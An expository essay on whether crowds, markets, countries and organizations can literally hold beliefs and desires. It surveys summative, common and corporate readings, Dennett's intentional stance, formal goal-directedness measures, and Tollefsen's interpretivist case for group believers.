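# Ascribing beliefs and values to crowds, publics and civilizations: the interpretivist view and its critics

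## What it means to say that a crowd or a country believes something

People ascribe beliefs, wishes and intentions to groups almost as readily as to one another. Journalists report what the electorate wants, lawyers argue over what a company knew, and scholars of international relations have modeled states as single players with objectives and opinions. Philosophers call such statements collective attitude ascriptions, and disagree about what they mean and whether any of them is literally true.

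People often say things like "the market expects a rate cut", "the country wants change" and "humanity does not care about the future". These sentences have the same grammar as sentences about a person, and it is fair to ask what facts would make each one true.

People usually judge what the market believes from a price. In late 2026, investors expected US interest rates to rise, and on November 18 EconoTimes' *CME FedWatch Puts December Quarter-Point Fed Hike Odds at 95.4%* (2026) reported the odds of an increase at the Federal Reserve's December meeting. The exchange company CME calculates that figure without surveying anyone, using the prices of federal funds futures, contracts whose value depends on a short-term interest rate that the Federal Reserve steers. A month earlier, all 100 economists in a Reuters poll forecast a December increase, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Poll Finds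 All 100 Economists Expect December Fed Rate Increase* (2026). The futures prices and the poll both indicated an increase, but either could have done so without the other.

People often cite an election as evidence that a country wants change. After the US midterms of November 2026, in which Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Done Waiting* (2026) concluded that Americans "want change now". But the ballots recorded choices between candidates, many Americans voted for the losing side, and others did not vote. Inferring a country's attitude from those choices requires some rule, which speakers seldom state.

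No price or election sums up what humanity as a whole believes or values. Someone who calls humanity indifferent to the future is usually describing its conduct, meaning what people together use up and leave behind. They may well grant that most individuals care a good deal about their grandchildren. If so, the statement is either an exaggeration or a claim about something other than each person's attitudes.

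### Attitudes and the actions they explain

Believing, wanting, hoping and intending are propositional attitudes, which are stances toward a proposition, roughly what a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives their standard form as "S A that P", with a subject, an attitude and a proposition. For example, Ahmed may hope that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while someone else doubts or fears the same thing. A person can believe something without thinking about it, as most adults believe that they have heads. The subject can grammatically be "the market" or "humanity" as easily as "Ahmed", and the dispute is over which of the resulting sentences can be true.

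Ascribing attitudes to people is useful because it helps explain what they do, but a belief explains an action only in combination with a desire. The belief that it will rain leads people to pick up an umbrella when they also want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep off water. Luke Roelofs states the general principle in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, which is that someone who desires an outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about will form an intention to perform that action. The principle has exceptions, because a stronger desire may get in the way or the person may fail to connect the belief with the desire. But it holds often enough that belief, desire and intention can each largely be defined by their links with the other two. A desire for an outcome, for example, is roughly a disposition to intend whatever one believes will produce it.

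This dependence makes it risky to infer attitudes from conduct, because the same behavior fits many pairs of belief and desire. A man who walks into the rain without an umbrella may expect the sky to clear, or he may know it will pour and enjoy getting wet. Inferring indifference from the way humanity treats its future is difficult for the same reason. People may not value what they are using up, or they may not believe they are using it up. A third possibility, with no close parallel in the individual case, is that every member of a collective wants the outcome and knows how to reach it but leaves the work to others. Roelofs counts such collective action problems among the standard ways in which a desire that everyone has can fail to make them act.

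### Three readings of a collective ascription

Christian List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, argues that ordinary talk conflates three different things. On the summative reading, which List calls aggregate, to say that a group believes something is to say that all or most of its members do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which people are scattered about a park when it suddenly starts to rain, and each of them runs to a shelter in the middle. An onlooker can truly say that the people in the park ran because they wanted to stay dry and believed the shelter would keep the rain off. The summative reading is enough here, because the explanation refers only to what each person wanted, believed and did.

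Searle contrasted this scene with an outdoor ballet whose choreography calls for all the dancers to converge on the same spot. The two groups perform the same actions, but the dancers intend to do something together. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, Searle held that no set of intentions of the form "I intend" adds up to "we intend", even when combined with mutual beliefs. If he is right, the summative reading works for the picnickers but leaves something out about the dancers.

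Saying that a country believes something leaves open whose views count and how many people must share them. In *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, Richard Pettigrew (2022) compares two claims about Russia. The claim that Russia believed in 1916 that Rasputin was evil naturally concerns all Russians then alive. The claim that in 1917 Russia expected milder peace terms from Germany than it got concerns the few diplomats negotiating at Brest-Litovsk, or perhaps only their chiefs. Pettigrew also considers how many people must agree. If 62,820,011 Russians thought Rasputin evil and 62,820,010 thought him good, he finds it a stretch to say that Russia believed him evil. He would accept the claim if 70% thought Rasputin evil and the rest had no opinion, but probably not if the rest thought him good.

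It can also matter which of the members' beliefs one counts. Pettigrew imagines 100 testers who watch a batch of pencil sharpeners go through 100 safety tests. Each tester is sure that the batch passed every test except one, a different one for each tester, so none of them believes that the batch is safe. Yet for each test, 99 of the 100 believe that the batch passed. Pettigrew thinks it is correct to say that the group believes the batch is safe, even though no member does. He concludes from such cases that people should give up group belief ascriptions in many contexts, because hearers often cannot tell which meaning a speaker intends. List asks only that speakers say which meaning they intend. On his account, a group has a summative attitude relative to some rule for combining opinions, and it is a mistake to look for one that holds whatever the rule.

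List also puts market expectations under this heading, though they fit it poorly. A trader who gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning, and who cares only about average returns, will pay up to 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the candidate wins. An observer can therefore treat a price of 60 cents as the market's degree of belief. But half the traders might put the chance at 80% and the other half at 40%. No trader would then put it at 60%, so it would be false that all or most members hold the belief ascribed to the market.

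On the common reading, as List defines it, a group holds an attitude when every member holds it, every member believes that every other member holds it, every member believes that every other member believes this, and so on without end. These further layers matter because people often act only when they know what others think or want. Roelofs describes five friends who would each like to go out to the bar together. None of them knows that the others want the same, so nobody makes the first move and they all stay at home. The group wants to go out on the summative reading but not on the common one, so only the common reading correctly predicts that they stay at home.

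People can also believe that others share an attitude that few of them actually hold. List cites a survey finding that in 1968 most white American adults greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. People who make this kind of mistake may go on complying with a practice that most of them privately dislike. The common reading is also very demanding when applied to a whole country. Taken strictly, it rules out ascribing a belief to the country if even one person dissents or has not heard what the rest think. Nor does knowing one another's attitudes by itself make people a unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) describes two people who each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow and know of each other's plans, but do not intend to visit it together.

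On the corporate reading, the attitude belongs to the group itself, and the members need not share it. Pettigrew gives the example of a three-person hiring committee that ranks four candidates. Every member puts Caleb third, but each of the other candidates is somebody's last choice, so after discussion the committee agrees to present Caleb as the best. It seems true that the committee believes Caleb is the best candidate, though no member believes it. Margaret Gilbert, who gave the summative reading its name, argued that members can also share a belief that their group lacks. Suppose a company sets up one committee on its dress code and another on its telephones, and by coincidence they have the same members. Every member thinks spandex is unsuitable for the office, and they all know that they agree. Even so, the dress code committee may have a view about spandex while the telephone committee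 has none.

List reserves corporate attitudes for groups that are agents in their own right, with beliefs, goals and a capacity to act on them. Pettigrew thinks this is too narrow, because a hiring committee's rules and habits alone can determine what it believes, even though it does so little that there is hardly any pattern of action to interpret. On either view, corporate attitudes are harder to explain than summative or common ones. Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello (2020) point out in *Hybrid collective intentionality* that summative and common attitudes are arguably just patterns in what individuals think, so it is fairly clear what makes ascriptions of them true. A corporate attitude needs some further account of the facts that ground it.

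### Quinton's doubt

The philosopher Anthony Quinton denied that any such account was needed. In his 1975 lecture "Social Objects", which List quotes, he allowed that people speak of the beliefs and emotions of groups but held that "these ways of speaking are plainly metaphorical". For Quinton, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist laws against trade unions is an indirect way of saying that all or most industrial workers are determined to resist them. On his view, the class itself has no mind, so it cannot literally be determined to do anything.

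This summative thesis is the natural starting point for a skeptic, because it accounts for many everyday ascriptions and posits no minds beyond those that everyone already accepts. It explains the cases of the two committees and Caleb less well. A defender of Quinton can answer that the hiring committee does not believe anything about Caleb. On this view, its members have agreed to act as if he were the best, and people can choose a policy in a way that they cannot choose a belief. Several philosophers prefer to speak of "acceptance" in such cases. The reply has some force for a committee's single announcement, but it is weaker for a large organization whose conduct over many years makes sense only in light of aims and assumptions that few of its members share. List agrees with Quinton about summative attitudes but denies that they are the only kind.

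### Organized groups and loose collectives

The strongest examples against Quinton are courts, committees and companies, which, unlike crowds, have roles and a procedure for reaching decisions. The judges of the US Supreme Court vote, for instance, and there are rules for what counts as a ruling of the court. A company has a board and officers. In *Groups with Minds of their Own*, Philip Pettit argues that a certain type of organization turns some collectives into subjects in their own right, with a mentality discontinuous with that of their members.

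A case that Brouwer and colleagues take from the philosopher Brian Epstein shows how much the procedure contributes. The board of Boston's transport authority can decide on subway fares only after an official, who is not a board member, has gavelled it into session. Suppose that all the members agree to raise fares. Their agreement is a decision by the board only if the gavel has fallen, so the members might not even know whether the board has made a decision.

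A loose collective consists of many people with no shared procedure for making decisions and acting on them. The people who happen to be in Times Square at noon are a loose collective, and so is humanity. A financial market is a less obvious example, because an exchange has strict rules and produces a price, but the rules govern trades between individuals, and no one has the job of turning the price into a decision of the market. The word "country" can refer to an organized group, such as the United States as a state, with its legislature and courts, or to a loose collective, such as the population whose mood Navigator Research described after the midterms.

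Loose collectives are the hard case because they have no procedure that could settle what they think. Observers who disagree about what a court holds can read its judgment, but there is no vote or ruling on whether humanity cares for its future, and a survey would measure only what individuals feel. List accordingly holds that loose collectives can have summative and common attitudes but not corporate ones. He compares a stampede to an avalanche, a destructive by-product of many small interactions with no agent behind it, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a group is an agent.

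That verdict depends on a theory of what it takes to have attitudes, and some such theories don't require procedures. According to interpretivism, a system has beliefs and desires if an observer can reliably predict it by treating it as a rational agent, a strategy that the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance. Pettigrew describes a university in which nobody believes that women's labor is worth less than men's, although the pay structures, promotion procedures and working environment are what one would expect if the university believed it. An interpretivist can ascribe the belief to the university from that pattern, without finding any member who holds it or any meeting that adopted it. Although a university is an organized group, the argument doesn't depend on its organization. If the pattern is enough to ascribe a belief to the university, a similar pattern might be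 enough for a market, a society or the human species.

The first question is when it is true that a loose collective believes or wants something. The second is whether, if it is true, the attitude has normative authority, in the sense that it gives anyone a reason to respect or promote what the collective wants.

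## The interpretivist test for having beliefs and desires

According to interpretivism, having beliefs and desires is a matter of predictability, so whether a crowd can have them depends on which predictions count and how good they must be. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) began with a chess-playing computer and distinguished three ways its opponent could predict its next move.

From the physical stance, the opponent uses the machine's physical state and the laws of nature to trace the effects of each input through the circuits. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice, and people mostly use it for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged computer will do nothing. From the design stance, the opponent ignores the physical details, assumes that the machine works as designed, and works out its next move from the program's instructions. From the intentional stance,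 the opponent also assumes that the design is good. He credits the computer with information about the board and with goals such as checkmate, works out the best move, and predicts that the computer will make it. These predictions fail wherever the program has a weakness, but the best chess programs had already become too complex for even their designers to follow, and no other method was practical.

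In 1971 Dennett called the computer an intentional system, meaning only that ascribing beliefs and desires to it helps people explain and predict what it does, not that it has beliefs. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, made the stronger claim on which interpretivism rests, that anything whose behavior the intentional stance predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense.

### Rules for ascribing attitudes

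Many pairs of belief and desire could explain the same conduct, as with the man who walks into the rain without an umbrella, so anyone taking the intentional stance needs rules for choosing among them. The fundamental rule in *True Believers* is to ascribe the beliefs and desires that the system ought to have, given its situation. It ought to believe all the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. Someone who watched a gun being loaded presumably knows that it is loaded. The same person probably doesn't know the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers in the room, because nobody cares about it. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually appeals to true beliefs. For example, a woman might believe something false because she knows that Jones said it, that Jones is clever, and that Jones had no wish to deceive her. Dennett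 guesses that the rule covers more than 90% of what anyone believes.

The observer first ascribes a few basic desires, including those for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds desires for whatever the system believes to be good for it or the best means to its ends. If the system uses language, the observer can ascribe much more specific desires. For example, nobody could ascribe to a diner a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelet and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy without hearing the order. A loose collective doesn't state its desires in words, so any desires that an observer ascribes to it are likely to be coarse.

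The observer also begins by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, meaning that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs, believes no contradictions, and acts to further its desires. The observer then weakens this assumption as the evidence requires. When a prediction fails, people first suppose that the other person did not hear or wanted something else, and only then question that person's rationality.

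For Dennett, a true believer is a system whose behavior is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance, meaning that the stance yields many predictions and they are right often enough. Having a particular belief means being a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. Neither condition refers to a brain or a body, which is why the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen could argue that organized groups meet both.

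### The lectern, the lightning and the thermostat

Dennett himself raises the worry that everything passes the test, using the lectern from which he was speaking as an example. Suppose the lectern believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with these attitudes would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett disqualifies it because the stance adds no predictive power. Observers already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. A perfect record of prediction is therefore not enough if observers could easily have made the same predictions without the stance.

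It is harder to dismiss the idea that lightning has beliefs and desires, because treating it that way gives advice that works. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking second-best paths, so you can protect a water pump by making a better path more obvious. Dennett declines to draw a line between things that really have beliefs and things that people merely find it useful to treat that way, and he lists clams and apple trees among the systems whose behavior can be predicted with some success by treating them as having beliefs and desires. But the single desire ascribed to lightning, to reach the ground, supports only a few kinds of prediction.

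An observer might grant a thermostat half a dozen beliefs, for example that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But an engineer could use the same mechanism to regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in the device makes its states about heat in particular. Dennett then imagines enriching its links to the world one at a time. He adds an eye that can recognize shivering occupants and an ear through which people can tell it how cold they are. He gives it some geography, so that it can conclude it is probably in a cold place if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also has it buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping.

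Each addition makes the thermostat more complicated inside and reduces the number of other settings in which it would still work. Eventually only one interpretation is practical, and observers can say that the thermostat has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in. Dennett thinks no single moment marks this change. He also concludes that a test stated wholly in terms of behavior still places substantial requirements on a believer's internal organization, though he does not think it obvious that each belief corresponds to a separate brain state. The same comparison can be made for collectives. A market whose prices fit many unrelated sets of beliefs and desires equally well is closer to the simple thermostat than to the enriched one.

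### A free choice with objective results

Whether an observer needs the intentional stance seems to depend on the observer's limitations. The philosopher Robert Nozick made this point by imagining Martians to whom people are as simple as thermostats are to clever engineers. In Dennett's version, the Martians can predict the closing Dow Jones average days in advance by calculating the movements of every particle on Wall Street, without treating anyone as a believer. If people have beliefs only from the standpoint of less intelligent observers, then whether someone has beliefs would seem to depend on who is observing them.

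Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. They can predict the exact finger movements with which a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors. But indefinitely many other movements, by many other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and the Martians do not see what all these have in common. He then imagines a Martian and a human competing to predict what will happen after a phone call. Mrs. Gardner's husband calls to say he will be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human, who hears only her side of the call, predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by tracking every particle along the route, and cannot understand how the human managed it.

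So adopting the stance is optional, but how well it would work is a fact that does not depend on whether anyone adopts it. A chess player who refuses to treat the computer as an opponent will still lose to it. In Dennett's Wall Street example, the brokers and their clients have the beliefs. He does not claim that the market itself believes anything, and he says that the stance is notoriously unable to predict a trader's exact purchases and sales.

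Dennett allows that sometimes there is no fact of the matter about what a person believes. When someone seems to be deceiving himself or to hold contradictory beliefs, the rules of attribution may not settle what he believes. Dennett thinks there is then nothing more to detect, though the intentional stance's failure and the reasons for it are objective facts. A strong realist would say that the person has definite beliefs which the stance cannot detect. Two rival interpretations may also predict a person's behavior about equally well. Dennett thinks this possibility is negligible in practice for human beings, because their behavior is rich enough to rule out nearly all rivals. There is less reason to dismiss it for anything simpler or less closely observed.

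### Patterns that shorten a description

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses an idea from information theory to explain what the Martians miss. He prints six frames of 900 dots, generated by a program that alternates ten black dots with ten white ones and then adds a different amount of random noise to each frame. Sending any frame dot by dot, as a "bit map", takes 900 bits. When there is little noise, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes fewer. In the noisiest frame, the list is so long that using the rule takes no fewer bits than the bit map. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description.

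The intentional stance can greatly shorten a description. Dennett illustrates this with John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbors. In principle, someone could arrange the cells into a working computer that plays chess. An observer who knew this could predict the computer's next move by looking for a good chess move, but anyone else would have to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

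The criterion can also be applied to a collective. Suppose that an observer checks a crowd outside a stadium once a minute for 100 minutes and notes whether it is moving toward the gate. Treating each observation as a coin flip costs one bit apiece. An intentional model holds that the crowd wants to get in and believes that the gate is open whenever the light above it is green. The observer and the person receiving the message both know when the light was green, and the model turns out to be right 90% of the time. If a model's error rate is e, the cost of recording where it goes wrong is about

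−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

bits per observation. At an error rate of 10% this comes to 0.47. Suppose that stating the intentional model takes another 20 bits. A third model says only that the crowd will do whatever it did a minute ago. It is right 88% of the time and takes 5 bits to state.

| Model | Accuracy | Bits for the observations | Bits to state the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
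| Coin flip | 50% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Intentional | 90% | 47 | 20 | 67 |
| Same as last time | 88% | 53 | 5 | 58 |

The intentional model describes a real pattern, since 67 bits is less than 100. But a rule that mentions no beliefs or desires does better, so a milder form of the complaint about the lectern applies, because observers could have made the predictions more simply without the intentional stance. Finding a real pattern is therefore not enough to identify a true believer. Anyone who ascribes attitudes to a crowd because the ascription predicts well should compare it with the best simple alternative as well as with chance.

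More observations would reverse this result if both accuracies hold. The intentional model saves about 0.06 bits per observation, so it makes up for its extra 15 bits after roughly 250 observations. The models also make mistakes at different times. "Same as last time" is wrong whenever the crowd changes its behavior, which happens 12 times in 100. The intentional model makes only 10 mistakes in total, so it must predict at least two of those changes correctly, and these may be the ones that matter to whoever controls the gate. The figure of 20 bits also depends on what the sender and receiver already share. Two people who are used to talking about wants and beliefs can say in a few words what a programmer would have to spell out.

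Dennett accepts trade-offs of this kind. He imagines Jones betting on a simple pattern with many errors while Brown bets on a complicated one with few. Both get rich, and neither can show that the other's pattern is an illusion. He then has them interpret a woman named Ella. Their overall records are equally good, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. Even if she kills herself, Jones may dismiss his failure as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Dennett holds that in such a case no deeper fact settles which of them described her real beliefs.

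### Charity and the irrational believer

Donald Davidson, the other main source of interpretivism, thought the differences between rival interpretations mattered less than Dennett does. In a passage that Dennett quotes, Davidson compared the interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. Dennett thinks the analogy fails because Brown and Jones expect different things to happen.

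Davidson asked how an interpreter could understand a speaker whose language she does not know at all, a task he called radical interpretation. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe the interpreter's circular problem. To learn what a sentence means, she has to know what the speaker believes, and to learn what he believes, she has to know what his sentences mean. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, which holds belief constant while the interpreter works out meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence, which means interpreting the speaker as largely consistent, and correspondence, which means taking him to respond to the same features of the world as the interpreter would and to be mostly right about them. Davidson thought charity was not optional, because interpretation is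 impossible without it. However, the method starts from sentences that a speaker holds true, and a crowd or a market has no such sentences of its own.

Charity and the intentional stance both start from the assumption of rationality, but people are often irrational. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s in his collected papers, argues that this defeats the idealized version of the theory. An ideally rational system believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so it cannot make a mistake in arithmetic. But an astronaut may send his craft into a spin because he miscalculated a setting by hand, or because he forgot about the asteroid he could see through the window. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he thinks quarters are worth 23 cents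 or wants to cheat him.

Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings. On the hard line, the ideal of rationality stands, and people cannot be described in terms of beliefs where they are irrational. This would make nonsense of the psychology of reasoning mistakes. The soft line uses a model of an imperfect agent, with whichever defects of memory or inference best predict the person's behavior. Stich prefers the soft line but thinks it makes the ideal unnecessary. In his view, people measure others against themselves, so they easily ascribe beliefs to someone who makes mistakes they might make, and have trouble with someone whose mistakes they cannot imagine making.

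He also doubts that there is any general answer to what a creature ought to believe. For example, it is unclear whether a frog should believe that there is a fly to its right or only that there is food there. Evolution does not supply the standard, because natural selection favors useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that avoids everything resembling a food that once made it ill will be wrong about many harmless foods, but it may live longer as a result.

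An interpretivist can account for much of this by building familiar errors into the model, though this makes the description longer. That is harder to do for loose collectives. Everyone can recognize a boy's slip in arithmetic, but nobody has a comparable sense of how a market or a civilization ordinarily goes wrong. If the observer may add a new defect after every failed prediction, the model will fit any behavior. A collective may also be too incoherent to interpret at all.

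Stich's other objection holds even if the intentional stance predicts behavior perfectly. Dennett had conceded that people would stop regarding certain humans as believers if they turned out to be organic puppets controlled remotely by Martians. Yet the puppets would be as predictable from the intentional stance as anyone else. Stich concludes that the ordinary notion of belief concerns what goes on inside the believer, as functionalists hold.

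### Formal versions of the stance

Several groups of researchers have since expressed the stance mathematically. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compared two families of explanation, devices and agents. A device maps its inputs directly to outputs, while an agent has a goal and usually takes the best available action toward it. They gave the two families equal starting odds and used Bayes' rule to determine which made the observed behavior more probable.

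The test case was a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The device explanation was that the triangle chose each move based on what lay in front of it and its previous move. The agent explanation was that it was heading for one of the balloons. Each explanation's score was the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the behavior, so lower is better. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation scored 18.0 and the agent explanation 37.5. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the scores were 18.2 and 11.3, which puts the odds in favor of an agent at more than 900 to 1. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was better explained as a device, although an observer might be tempted to say that it wanted to avoid walls.

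Whether a system is judged to be an agent can depend on which kinds of agent the observer considers. In one trajectory, the triangle headed toward one balloon and then changed course for another. The device explanation scored 64.5, against 92.1 for an agent with a fixed goal, where a lower score is better. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, the agent explanation scored 30.3. A crowd whose aims shift during an afternoon could likewise be judged a device or an agent, depending on whether the observer considers agents that change goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also points out that the experiments covered only small gridworlds.

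MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use chance as the baseline instead of a rival mechanism. They calculate how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal, with whatever degree of skill fits best, than by assuming that it chooses at random. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69, but so does one that always goes away from it. The score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. It doesn't show whether the mouse seeks or avoids cheese, though the researchers note that a minus sign could mark the difference. The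 crowd at the stadium would score well, beating chance by about 53 bits, but this measure would not compare the goal-based prediction with the simpler rule.

The most general results come from a pair of papers that treat the stance as a relation between behavior and possible goals. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025, first released in 2024) allow an observer to attribute a goal and a set of beliefs to a system whenever its behavior would be the best way to reach that goal if those beliefs were true. They prove that every system, like the lectern, admits at least one such attribution, though it may be trivial. For example, if nothing a system does could affect its success, then whatever it does is optimal. Any system that behaves deterministically also admits an attribution that makes its actual behavior uniquely optimal. The observer can suppose the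 system believes that it will lose all hope of success if it ever does anything else.

The beliefs an observer attributes to an agent depend closely on the goal the observer attributes to it. For example, suppose an agent wants to succeed at least once. Its first step has a 90% chance of succeeding and leading to room X. If it fails, the agent ends up in room Y, which looks the same. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. The agent should choose B, because its choice matters only in Y. An observer could explain this choice equally well by saying that the agent thinks it is probably in X but has nothing left to gain there, or that it is certain it is in Y.

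McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) supply the proofs in the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, and question Orseau and colleagues' assumption that behavior can, even in principle, separate agents from non-agents. They acknowledge that their framework does not yet determine which of the permissible attributions is better. One way to choose is by description length. The belief that everything depends on doing exactly what one does takes as long to write down as the behavior itself, so attributing it saves nothing over the bit map. Because optimality alone excludes almost nothing, telling believers from lecterns depends on compression and comparison with simpler rivals.

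Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more skeptical. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system, and so cannot measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs toward cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the score depends on which goal the observer writes down. Dennett could accept most of this, since he holds that the observer chooses the model and the world determines how well it predicts. They also point out that the standard models describe one agent in an environment with no other agents, which is a more serious problem for interpreting collectives. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each has to anticipate the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A crowd contains thousands of people who respond to one another.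 Treating it as a single agent avoids the calculation, but assumes that the crowd, rather than its members, is the right thing to interpret.

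## Tollefsen's argument that groups pass the test

Deborah Tollefsen argues that some organized groups are believers in the same sense that people are. Dennett had called something a true believer if the intentional stance predicts its behavior well, and Tollefsen applied this idea to organizations in *Organizations as true believers* (2002). The philosopher Peter French held that corporations are morally responsible persons, and one of his defenders had already used Dennett's work to argue that corporations have beliefs and desires. In *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* (2002), Tollefsen added that certain groups literally have the beliefs and desires ascribed to them, and that social scientists have good reason to accept explanations that rely on such ascriptions.

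Her argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anything whose behavior observers can explain and predict well from the intentional stance is a believer.
2. Observers can explain and predict the behavior of some groups well from the intentional stance.
3. Therefore, some groups are believers.

The conclusion follows, so a critic has to reject one of the premises. The premise about what makes something a believer is interpretivism itself. Tollefsen set out her view at length in her 2015 book *Groups as Agents*. In a review with the same title, Ritchie points out that Tollefsen assumes interpretivism in the book without arguing for it, as Tollefsen acknowledges. Someone who thinks beliefs are internal states with particular causes and effects has no reason to accept the argument.

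Tollefsen argues in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that two rival theories of group attitudes at most describe different ways in which groups come to have beliefs, which gives her a reason to prefer interpretivism. According to Margaret Gilbert, a group believes something when its members jointly commit themselves to believing it "as a body", whatever each of them privately thinks. According to Raimo Tuomela, a group believes what its members with authority, such as a board of directors, have accepted as the group's view. But if General Motors and the Federal Reserve both believe that interest rates should fall, they may have reached that belief in quite different ways, and a theory should explain what makes it the same belief. An interpretivist can answer that the same ascription makes sense of what both of them do.

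### Predicting the Ford Motor Company

Tollefsen gives the example of predicting how Ford will respond to a rise in gas prices. An observer who assumes that Ford wants to make money, and that it knows how expensive fuel affects demand for heavy vehicles, can work out roughly what it will do. The observer doesn't need to know what the president said to the other managers, just as we can predict that a friend will take an umbrella without knowing what her neurons are doing. Many different conversations among the managers could have led to the same decision. As Ritchie reports, Tollefsen thinks ascriptions to groups often reveal patterns that people would otherwise miss, which is also Dennett's reply to the Martians.

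The example would be stronger with a record of such predictions, compared with those of a simple rule, such as that Ford will do whatever it did the last time gas prices rose.

Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, doubts that treating groups as agents helps people predict them, because members often have an incentive to misrepresent what they believe. Suppose a board of three will build a new plant only if a majority votes that demand will rise and a majority votes that the plant can be ready in time. Ana believes both. Ben believes only that demand will rise, and Cara believes only that the plant can be ready. If they all vote honestly, each proposition gets two votes and the board builds the plant. But Ben thinks building it would be a mistake, and he cares more about stopping it than about voting honestly on demand, so he votes that demand will not rise. The board then officially holds that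 demand will not rise, although two of its three members believe it will.

An observer who ascribed to the board the beliefs it ought to have, given its evidence, would have predicted that it would build. Someone who knew what Ben wanted could have made a better prediction. The problem is limited, because once the board has announced its judgment, observers can use that judgment to predict what the board will do next. How often members vote this way is an empirical question, and it probably varies between groups.

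### A point of view and a voice

Tollefsen requires more than successful prediction. In her dissertation, *Interpreting Organizations* (2002), she argues that an interpretable agent must also have a rational point of view. This is a standpoint from which the agent's own actions make sense and from which it deliberates, and it must be a source of authority and responsibility. Ritchie adds that this point of view allows the agent to assess whether its attitudes are consistent and true.

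A company can meet this condition fairly easily. If its directors notice that it has promised both to reduce its debt and to build an expensive plant, they can abandon one of the plans. Certain people have the authority to announce the change, and the company must answer for what it does, as BP did when it paid fines for spilling oil in the Gulf of Mexico. Tollefsen has in mind corporations, governments, universities and research teams, which have decision procedures and survive changes in membership.

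Tollefsen also takes from Davidson the requirement that an agent produce speech that others can interpret. Organizations produce plenty of it in contracts, reports and press releases. These documents let observers ascribe quite specific attitudes to an organization, just as a diner's order lets others ascribe a specific desire to the diner.

These conditions make Tollefsen's test stricter than Dennett's. A chess computer is highly predictable from the intentional stance, but it doesn't answer for its moves or discuss its beliefs. Dogs would also fail the speech requirement. An interpretivist who wants to count dogs and chess computers as believers could apply the conditions only to groups, but would then have to explain why groups must meet a higher standard.

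Ritchie also asks who the interpreter is. Tollefsen relies on how people actually interpret one another, but people make mistakes, and two analysts might disagree about whether Ford believes it should lower the price of its SUVs. If that question has one answer, the theory seems to need an idealized interpreter who doesn't make mistakes. Interpretivists then have to say what that interpreter is allowed to know.

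### The minimal view

The minimal view drops Tollefsen's extra conditions and holds that any collective has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behavior well by taking the intentional stance toward it. Dennett's 1971 definition of an intentional system is about as permissive, because it requires ascriptions of belief and desire to work only some of the time, but it was not yet a theory of belief. Tollefsen rejects the minimal view, as do Christian List and Philip Pettit, who apply the stance to groups but add conditions of rationality.

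Kocourek, in *Collective Belief and the Intentional Strategy*, comes close to it. He applies the stance to any group whose attitudes observers cannot easily infer from its members' attitudes. In one of his cases, half of a government is certain that an attack is coming and the other half is certain that it isn't, so they compromise on a modest increase in military spending. An outsider can explain the increase by saying that the government thinks an attack is somewhat probable, though no minister thinks so. In another case, only the chief of police has heard about a crime, but the criminals are right to say "the police know about us", because they can expect the whole force to act.

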